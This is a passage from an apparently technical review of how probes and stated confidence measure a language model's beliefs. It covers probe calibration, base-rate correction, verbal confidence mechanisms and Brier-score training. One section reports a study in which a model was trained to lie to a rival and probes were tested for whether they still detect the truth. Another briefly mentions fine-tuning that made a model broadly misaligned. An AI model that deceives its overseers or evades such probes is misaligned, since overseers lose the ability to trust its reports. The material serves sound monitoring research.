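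The label can also be another probe's output. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* trains a correctness probe on activations from after the model has answered, then trains a second predictor to reproduce that probe's output from activations before the answer. Using the second predictor takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer, but it reproduces any miscalibration in the first probe's output.

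When two possible labels agree on every training example, you can't tell from the data which one the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026) built a game to show this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the model should give are the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either.

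Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival in every test trial. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. This is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, so it doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game called for. Probes trained on both kinds of trial ranked the true bit perfectly from the same activations. They had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the true bit from the answer the game called for. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may only be detecting a retained copy of it.

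### The length of the weights sets how extreme the output is

Doubling a linear probe's weight vector w and bias b doubles its log-odds, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.988, but the ranking of inputs stays the same. The scale of the output therefore depends on how long w becomes during training.

If true and false examples overlap, large weights worsen the log score because they make the probe assign high probability to the wrong label on some examples. If a set of weights separates the two groups perfectly, multiplying those weights by any number above 1 moves every output closer to its label and improves the log score. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that under gradient descent the weights then grow without limit, while their direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. The outputs therefore approach 0 and 1, whatever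 the true frequencies are.

Researchers prevent this with a penalty on the squared length of w. Many software packages set the penalty's strength through a number C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Suppose a dataset has 800 true and 800 false statements, and a single activation that is always +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The weight then solves w = 1600C / (1 + exp(w)).

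| C | Weight | Output for a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 5.64 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 9.71 | 0.99994 |

All four probes classify every statement correctly and have an AUROC of 1. The difference between 0.52 and 0.99994 comes entirely from the penalty.

Real truth probes can be close to this situation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. With more activations than examples, some set of weights will separate the statements under almost any labelling, even a random one, so the penalty has to set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues put all activations on a common scale and used C = 0.01. Jayabahu left the activations unscaled and used C = 1, so a reading of 0.9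 from one probe needn't mean the same as 0.9 from the other.

More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) analysed logistic regression without a penalty on data generated by a logistic model. Even with many more examples (n) than activations (d), the fitted probabilities were too extreme by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, but they also found overconfidence in tests on real data.

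The overconfidence arises because the fitted weights never point in exactly the right direction, so part of each score comes from activations unrelated to the label. If the fitted weights have the same length as the true ones but lie at an angle θ to them, examples with a fitted score of s have average true log-odds of s × cos θ. At 45 degrees, a score of 4.60, which the probe outputs as 0.99, corresponds to average log-odds of 3.25, or 0.96. The true log-odds also vary around that average, which further lowers the frequency of positive labels.

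A penalty usually improves calibration by shrinking the weights, although the table shows that too strong a penalty makes the probe underconfident. Bai and colleagues note that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an output falls, so researchers who want usable probabilities should choose C by the log score on held-out examples. Even a calibrated probe's outputs match the true probabilities only on average. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) calls calibration a very partial fix because examples with the same output can still have different true probabilities.

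### The training mix sets the intercept

The constant b has its own condition. If the penalty doesn't apply to b, training stops adjusting it when the outputs p and labels y have the same total over the training examples:

sum of (p − y) = 0

A probe's average output on its training data equals the share of positive labels. A probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements averages 0.5 on those statements, even if the overseer uses it on claims of which only one in a thousand is true.

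An overseer who knows the base rate can correct for this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true given its activations h are

P(true | h) / P(false | h) = [P(h | true) / P(h | false)] × [P(true) / P(false)]

Only the last factor contains the base rate. Let π₀ be the base rate in the training data and π the base rate in deployment. Taking logarithms in both settings and subtracting gives

log-odds in deployment = log-odds from the probe + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀))

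The correction adds the same constant to every reading. It changes b but not w, so AUROC stays the same.

Suppose a probe trained on balanced data outputs 0.99, but only 0.1% of claims in deployment are true. The output has log-odds of 4.60. The base rate has log-odds of 0 in training and −6.91 in deployment, so the corrected log-odds are 4.60 − 6.91 = −2.31, a probability of about 9%. The output is strong evidence for the claim, but not strong enough to outweigh how rare true claims are. An output of 0.999 would be corrected to exactly 50%.

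The correction keeps the size of an error the same in log-odds but can change it in probability. Suppose the probe reads 0.99 when it should read 0.97, an error of 0.02 in probability or 1.12 in log-odds. After correction, the two readings become 9% and 3%, which are still 1.12 apart in log-odds, but one probability is now almost three times the other. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before anyone relies on their probabilities. An overseer should therefore calibrate the probe on data with the training base rate before adding the correction.

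### When the base-rate correction is valid

The derivation assumes that P(h | true) and P(h | false), the distributions of activations for true and false claims, are each the same in training and deployment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a classifier used during a disease outbreak, when more patients have the disease but its symptoms are unchanged. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that the assumption suits many diagnoses because the disease causes the features that doctors observe. It is less suitable when the features help cause the outcome.

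For probes, the correction is safest when the researchers changed the mix of correct and incorrect answers themselves. *Future Confidence Distillation* limits either label, correct or incorrect, to 65% of the examples. Suppose a model is right on 85% of the original questions, and a researcher randomly discards correct answers until they make up 65%. The remaining correct answers are still typical, so the correction's assumption holds. The correction adds 1.12 to the log-odds, the difference between the log-odds of 85% and 65%, which raises a reading of 0.50 to 0.75.

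The assumption is much less safe when the base rate changes because the kind of claim has changed. A truth probe may be trained on false statements that put cities in the wrong country, then applied to false claims that subtly misread a contract. The activations for these misreadings may look more like those for true statements, so a reading of 0.99 would be weaker evidence than it was in training, and the corrected 9% would be too high. A model's accuracy can also fall because the questions are harder, which may change the activations behind both correct and incorrect answers.

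Sturgeon and colleagues found that putting statements into a chat format shifted a probe's scores up or down together, so they compared scores instead of interpreting single values. They rescaled each probe so that 0 was the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. Rescaling makes changes in score comparable across models, but a value of 0.43 on that scale isn't a probability. An overseer can correct a uniform shift with labelled examples in the new format, but can't detect it from the base rates alone.

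### How well calibrated are probes in practice?

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests whether a probe's raw output can serve as a probability. The main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events. The probe is trained to predict whether a forecast was correct. The test used 302 questions with ten forecasts each, plus two sets of questions from other news sources.

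| Source of questions | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

On the main test, AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe was no better at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones, but its numbers were closer to the true frequencies. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it.

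The probe kept its advantage on the new sources, but its error on Al Jazeera questions was more than three times its error on the main test, and larger than the error of stated confidence on familiar questions. The base-rate correction would fix this if the share of correct forecasts were the only thing that had changed, but other things changed too. For example, the Sky Sports prompts didn't include the retrieved news articles that most training prompts had. An overseer would need labelled questions from the new source to check the probe.

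The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on many labelled forecasts, while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. On competition maths problems, the researchers gave stated confidence the same advantage by recalibrating it on labelled data. For a model trained to state its confidence accurately, stated confidence was then better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

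The calibrated forecasting probe multiplied two learned summaries of each token's activations, averaged the products over the text and took a weighted sum of the results, so it wasn't strictly linear. A probe that instead used a learned weighted average of the tokens ranked forecasts well but was persistently overconfident. How a probe combines tokens therefore also affects its scale. The researchers kept the version of each probe with the lowest log score on held-out questions, which limits overconfidence much as a penalty does.

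The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence in two models that the researchers had not trained to forecast. ECE fell from 0.287 for stated confidence to 0.054 for the probe in GLM-4.7-Flash, and from 0.255 to 0.102 in GLM-4.5-Air. The gains in ranking are less certain because these probes read the model's written reasoning, which often contained a draft answer. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's AUROC advantage on forecasts without a draft answer in the reasoning was 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero.

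*Future Confidence Distillation* found a similar pattern in five open models. Probes on activations taken after the answer had a lower ECE than stated confidence, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on maths. The training and test questions had the same mix of correct and incorrect answers, so these results don't show how well calibrated the probes would be at a different base rate.

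### Steering and examples add up in log-odds

If a direction in the activations represents a belief in log-odds, as a probe's formula implies, then equal steps along that direction should change the belief by equal numbers of log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* using activation steering, which adds a multiple m of a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind of prompt from the average for a contrasting kind.

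They combined steering with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains examples of the behaviour the model should adopt. With N examples, their formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The term a·m is the effect of steering, b is the model's starting point, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. When α is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the model's prior and the examples as evidence, so the two add as they do in Bayes' rule.

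Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −4, the examples add 3 and steering adds 2:

| Intervention | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.02 |
| Steering only | −2 | 0.12 |
| Examples only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | 1 | 0.73 |

The two interventions raise the probability by 0.10 and 0.25 separately, and by 0.71 together. Their effects add on the log-odds scale, even though the combined increase in probability is larger than the sum of the separate increases.

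The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including a narcissistic one. The model saw up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, then answered yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement. The formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's token probabilities.

This supports comparing probes and token probabilities in log-odds, but it doesn't show that their units match. The constant a has to be estimated from the model's behaviour, so a rise of 1 in a probe's score could correspond to a rise of 0.5 or 3 in the log-odds of saying "yes". The formula describes averages over many questions, and only for choices between two options. It broke down under strong steering, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The "belief" in these experiments is a tendency to answer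 like a persona, which may behave differently from a belief in a factual claim.

### Does the probe read the model or the labels?

Truth probes are trained on labels that reflect what people know, but an overseer may want to learn what the model believes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to equating the two in truth probing. For example, a researcher can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau, or may have learned something wrong about it. Training still pushes the probe to output "false" using whatever features of the activations help, so the probe may learn a pattern that matches the labels without corresponding to any belief of the model.

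The objection also applies to the size of the probe's output. An output of 0.5 may mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe is too weak to find what the model represents. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a sigmoid turns any score into a number between 0 and 1 without making it a calibrated probability. Even if researchers calibrate the probe, they use the same human labels.

A linear probe can use only information already in the activations, and researchers can test whether the model uses it too. A probe that had merely memorised its labels would fail on new topics. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probes trained on random labels scored near chance on new maths problems, while those trained on the real labels did well. The forecasting probes' outputs also tended to move with the model's stated forecasts when the researchers removed a news article from the prompt.

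Steering can also test whether a model's output depends on the direction a probe finds. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave 16 models the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activations along the probe's truth direction. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending compared with a random ending of the same length. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for their own probe and 0.155 for a probe based on the difference between average activations. So the models' outputs depend on the directions these probes find. But a third probe had an effect of 0.411 even though it generalised poorly to other topics, so a steering effect alone doesn't show that a probe measures truth reliably.

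The reply shows that some probes find information that the model uses, but it doesn't establish the scale of their outputs. A steering test checks a probe's direction, and doubling the probe's weights would double its log-odds without changing that direction. So an overseer can't use the test to determine whether a probe should give a claim a probability of 0.9 or 0.99. The objection matters less for correctness probes, because an overseer who wants to know how often answers are right can use a calibrated one without deciding whether its output is the model's credence.

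To test whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or the truth, researchers need claims where the two differ, such as popular misconceptions that the model consistently endorses. The probe's output on these claims should be high if it tracks belief and low if it tracks truth.

Sturgeon and colleagues ran a related test in which models spoke as historical figures. They collected claims that are false today but that those figures would have accepted. For Darwin, one such claim was that a luminiferous aether transmits light. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the personas almost perfectly, but the probe's score for these claims rose by only 0.05 on the scale from false to true. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the score for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. The probe's score therefore doesn't simply follow what the model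 says in character. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may still track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Comparisons like these also depend on whether researchers retrain the probe for each condition. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions about deceiving the rival. Under one of these prompts, a probe retrained for that prompt had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth on rival trials, while a probe trained on another prompt had 0.986. Both had been perfect on held-out ally trials. Researchers have a reason to retrain probes after fine-tuning, because it can change the direction that best separates true from false, but retraining can also change what the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes for the fine-tuned models and also tested the misaligned models with the original probe, which showed shifts at least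 as large as the retrained probes did.

### Probes with a third outcome

A probe with only two outcomes, true and false, has to place every claim somewhere between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this misrepresents claims the model has no information about. They created statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain.

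Their alternative trains three probes, which separate true, false and "neither" statements from everything else. Each examines all the tokens in a statement, because the evidence may not be in the last one. A softmax then combines their scores g into three probabilities:

p(outcome) = exp(α·g + β) / sum of exp(α·g + β) over the three outcomes

Each outcome has its own α and β, which are fitted to labelled data and set the scale and intercept, as the weights and constant do in a two-outcome probe. Across the 16 models, this method classified statements better than the two-outcome probes and kept more of its accuracy on new topics.

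*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* interprets the three outcomes as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. It counts a claim as believed when "true" is the most likely outcome, which can happen at a probability just above one third. This standard is much weaker than requiring a credence above 0.5.

To compare a three-outcome reading with a token probability or a stated percentage, an overseer must decide how to treat "neither". Suppose a probe gives 0.30 to true, 0.10 to false and 0.60 to "neither". The credence could be 0.30 if "neither" counts against the claim, 0.75 if the overseer drops it and renormalises, or 0.60 if half of it goes to each side. The belief-stability paper tried the first two approaches when estimating how well beliefs hold up alongside other claims. Both approaches ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways, but renormalising pushed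 the stability scores towards 1. An overseer should report all three probabilities, since 0.75 alone doesn't show that the probe put most of the probability on "neither".

The base-rate correction also works for three outcomes. The overseer multiplies each probability by the outcome's base rate in deployment divided by its base rate in training, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 38% of the training statements were true, 38% false and 24% "neither", but only 5% of claims in deployment are "neither" and the rest are split evenly between true and false. The reading of 0.30 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.60 for "neither" then becomes 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Researchers choose how many invented statements to include in training, so the raw probability of "neither" partly reflects that choice.

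The objection about supervised labels also applies to the label "neither". Invented statements contain unfamiliar names, so the probe may be detecting those names instead of a lack of belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say such probes still need testing on more natural cases of missing knowledge. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how much the labels matter by retraining three-outcome probes under different definitions of the outcomes and checking which true statements change category. An overseer could use the same check to find claims whose classification depends on the definition of "neither".

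## How does a model put a number on its confidence, and how far off is the number?

A model that writes "90%" could calculate the number when the user asks, by looking back over the question and its answer, or it could retrieve an estimate it formed while finishing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* and found that models mostly retrieve an earlier estimate. The printed number is a coarse version of that estimate, and it can be too high or too low.

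### Where the number comes from

Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained, in order, the question, the model's answer, a line break, a request for a confidence rating and a final colon. At each token, the network can use only that token and earlier ones, so at the line break it has processed the answer but not the request for a rating.

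The first test, activation patching, used answers that the model had rated highly. The researchers replaced the input for each answer token with an average from other questions, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the line break recovered part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring them at the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in layers after about 30. Restoring them at the token just after the line break had no effect.

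The activations at the line break might have stored the answer itself rather than an estimate of confidence. To check, the researchers copied them from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions had much less effect.

Attention is the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Kumaran and colleagues blocked particular attention links in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

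| Blocked link | Digits that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From question and answer to final colon | About 10%, the same as a control | None |
| From answer to line break | About 20% | 22–28 |
| From line break to final colon | About 21% | 30–36 |

The order of the layers suggests information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But even the most effective block left about 80% of the digits unchanged, so there must be other routes. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one. In the original, longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them also carried the information. Most of the results held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers.

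The retrieved estimate reflects more than the answer's token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model also evaluates how well the answer fits the question, which helps explain why stated confidence and token probability can disagree. Stated confidence was still worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for average token log-probability. Some of what the model adds to token probability may have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

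Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise a model's stated confidence. Two 3-billion-parameter models answered questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the correct ones and studied the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings. Fewer than 0.6% of the network's connections, mostly in the middle and late layers, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Shifting the activations of ten components lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on one dataset from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B.

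These components affect the model's stated confidence, but they may not be specific to overconfidence. The selected cases are those where the model is more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one, as it would be if it simply believed the wrong answer. The same components might therefore produce high numbers for well-founded beliefs too. On Llama, the stronger intervention had a lower ECE than a weaker one (0.020 versus 0.063) but a worse Brier score (0.161 versus 0.146). The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger intervention must have made the numbers worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

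### A hundred and one values, of which models use about twenty

Models that state their confidence as a percentage use few of the 101 whole numbers available. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B labeled the sentiment of sentences in the SST-2 dataset. It stated only eight distinct confidence values across the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences.

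Larger models also give the same few confidence ratings most of the time. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were correct.

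A model's stated confidence depends partly on which numbers it tends to choose. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. Models also kept choosing round numbers on odd scales such as 0 to 73. In every model they tested, a scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly higher metacognitive efficiency than one from 0 to 100. Metacognitive efficiency measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's performance on the task would allow. With the 0 to 20 scale, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick.

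Some models round their confidence ratings more than others. In one test, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the ratings from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. The share for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 18%, about what you would expect from a model with no preference for multiples of five.

Coarse ratings give an overseer few thresholds to choose from. Suppose the overseer wants the labels it keeps to be at least 98% accurate overall. In the SST-2 data, discarding the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold discarded 39.7%, because so many labels had the same rating.

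Coarseness can also mislead researchers who compare methods. A common measure is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Joining the points on that curve with straight lines credits a method with thresholds it doesn't have. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that one method, the share of four sampled answers that agree, ranked first of five when they used straight lines and last when they used steps.

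### Recovering a finer reading from the digits

An overseer who can see the probabilities of the digits can average over them. For two-digit percentages, Merdjanovska and colleagues use

reading = sum over d of 10d × P(tens digit is d) + sum over d of d × P(units digit is d)

The model that was asked about Lake Baikal puts probability 0.55 on writing "90", 0.30 on "95", 0.10 on "80" and 0.05 on "99". It prints 90, but the average of the four numbers, weighted by probability, is 90.95. If on another question it puts 0.55 on "90", 0.30 on "70" and 0.15 on "60", it prints 90 again, although the weighted average is only 79.5, more than 11 points lower.

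The formula only approximates this average, because a commercial interface usually returns probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit the model wrote. In the Baikal case, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.90 and 8 with probability 0.10, so it contributes 89 points. After a 9, the units digit is 0 with probability 0.61, 5 with probability 0.33 and 9 with probability 0.06, so it contributes about 2.2 points. The formula therefore gives 91.2, while the exact average is 90.95. The error can't exceed nine points times the total probability of the other tens digits, which is 0.9 points here.

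The formula also works only if the number has two digits and each digit is a separate token. An overseer has to handle "100" separately, because the formula uses only the first two digits and would give 10.

On SST-2, digit weighting increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. An overseer who wants 98% accuracy would then need to discard 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Averaged over four datasets, though, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Digit weighting therefore breaks ties between answers with the same printed number but barely reduces overconfidence. Asking the model for its two best guesses, with a probability for each, improved both measures more, to 0.689 and 0.202, but took somewhat more computation.

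### Overconfident answers and cautious forecasts

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models several sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 59%, but underconfident on school science and reading comprehension, where they did well.

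The researchers also built LifeEval, a test with adjustable difficulty. They give a model someone's sex and a minimum age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within a certain number of years. Life tables give the true probability.

| Margin | Mean stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

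Models can be too cautious when they forecast news and sports. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast events on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes. The prompt includes the latest market prices, so a model could copy them. Most models gave lower probabilities than the market did to propositions that turned out to be true. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an extreme forecast, even when the market was nearly certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave higher probabilities than the market when prices were around 0.5 to 0.6, but was more cautious when prices were highest.

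This comparison doesn't prove that the models were too cautious, because it includes only propositions that came true, and for those a higher probability always looks better. A forecast of 0.90 against a market price of 0.97 is too cautious only if such events happen more than 90% of the time. Across the full benchmark of 1,367 events, the market had an ECE of 0.069, while the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight had ECEs between 0.041 and 0.067. The evidence for hedging is strongest for Llama 4 Scout, which also had the worst Brier score of the five.

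### Is it the task, the prompt or the model?

Models can be underconfident about facts, as they were on the easy science questions, and overconfident about the future. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, together with news summaries. When the prompt asked directly for a probability, the models were mostly overconfident about events they thought likely. Qwen3-32B was close to certain about events that happened half the time.

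Difficulty explains more of the error in stated confidence than the type of task does. Psychologists have long known that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever stated confidence changes less than accuracy does. In LifeEval, the true probabilities for the two margins are 4.7 apart in log-odds, but the stated ones are 2.1 apart. A straight line through those two points would predict a stated probability of 87% when the true probability is 97%. Two averages are far too few to establish such a line, but the line shows how one tendency could produce both overconfident answers to hard questions and underconfident forecasts of near-certain events.

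Whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident also depends on how researchers group the data. Suppose half of all events have a true probability of 0.95 and half have 0.55. A model always forecasts one of these two values, but gives the wrong one for a quarter of the events in each group. For events with a true probability of 0.95, its average forecast is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85, so it looks underconfident. Of the events to which it gives 0.95, only 85% happen, by the same arithmetic, so it looks overconfident. LifeEval groups questions by their true probability, and the Prophet Arena comparison uses the market price as a stand-in for it. Lu's calibration plots group events by the model's own forecast. The studies could therefore find opposite errors even in the same model.

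The prompt matters too, so noise of this kind can't explain everything. Lu also gave the models the same news summaries and asked them to write a scene, set after the event, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. In these scenes, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Lu grouped the events by forecast under both prompts, so the change of prompt must have caused the difference.

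Models also differ under identical prompts. In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew as questions became harder. A coefficient of 1 means roughly that stated confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and 0 means that it adjusts fully. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. Reasoning models as a group stated 53.5% confidence on average and achieved 54.2% accuracy, while chat models stated 66.5% and achieved 52.8%.

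An overseer therefore shouldn't apply a fixed discount, such as subtracting the nine points by which the 11 models were overconfident on average. That would make the numbers less accurate on easy questions and for models that already hedge. The overseer has to measure the size and direction of the error on labelled questions of similar difficulty, using the same model and the same prompt.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest number

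Instead of correcting the number afterwards, developers can train the model to state a better one. The training needs a proper scoring rule as its loss, such as the Brier score. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states c. The Brier loss is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

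The second term doesn't depend on c. The first is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating p.

Some sensible-looking losses lack this property. If the loss is the absolute difference between c and the outcome, its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p). This falls as c rises whenever p is above 0.5, so the model minimizes its expected loss by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not.

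| Stated confidence when p = 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 0.95 | 0.273 | 0.320 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Here p is the probability that the answer is correct, given what the model can tell about it. If a model firmly believes a common misconception, the loss still rewards low stated confidence, provided the model can learn to recognise questions that invite such misconceptions. This training makes stated confidence a better predictor of correctness, but not always a more faithful report of what the model believes.

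### Fine-tuning on the Brier score

*ConfTuner* trains a model on the average Brier loss over the numbers from 0 to 100 that it might write:

loss = sum over i of q(i) × (y − i/100)²

where q(i) is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the derivation above, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole percentage closest to p. The method needs only a label for each answer, with no target confidence. A fully trained model would leave digit weighting nothing to recover, since the printed number would already be the best one available.

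The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Its results on four other datasets were uneven, with ECE falling from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia but only from 0.377 to 0.196 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from an average of 0.378 to 0.287 over all five datasets, and hardly changed on grade-school maths. On one dataset, the trained Ministral 8B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.515).

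A Llama model trained with ConfTuner gave better confidence estimates for GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o did, with an average ECE of 0.097 instead of 0.164. However, an overseer who uses this method is measuring Llama's confidence in the answers, not GPT-4o's.

### Calibration rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model only for correct answers. A method called RLCR subtracts the Brier loss from that reward. With z = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

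R = z − (c − z)²

The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, rather than giving a bad answer and admitting that it is bad. If it states c = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The expected reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance.

The reward has the right optimum, but training may not reach it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows why. Before training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Let π(i) be the probability of writing number i, u(i) the expected reward for it, and J the average reward over all numbers. The slope of J with respect to the logit of i is

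π(i) × (u(i) − J)

A model trained with a Brier reward is slow to learn confidence levels it rarely writes, even when they are accurate. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes either 95% or 30%. The expected reward is −0.633 for writing 95% and −0.210 for writing 30%. If the model writes 30% only one time in a hundred, the slope that pushes it towards 30% is 0.004. If it wrote 30% three times in ten, the slope would be 0.089, about 21 times as large.

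The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target. The target is halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the response is correct, or halfway between the success rate and 0 if it is wrong. If 40% of the responses are correct, correct ones get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20, so the average target is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40, which matches the success rate. The researchers then balance the training data so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

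The main tests trained Qwen3-8B on maths and then tried it on eight maths benchmarks and eight others, mostly trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
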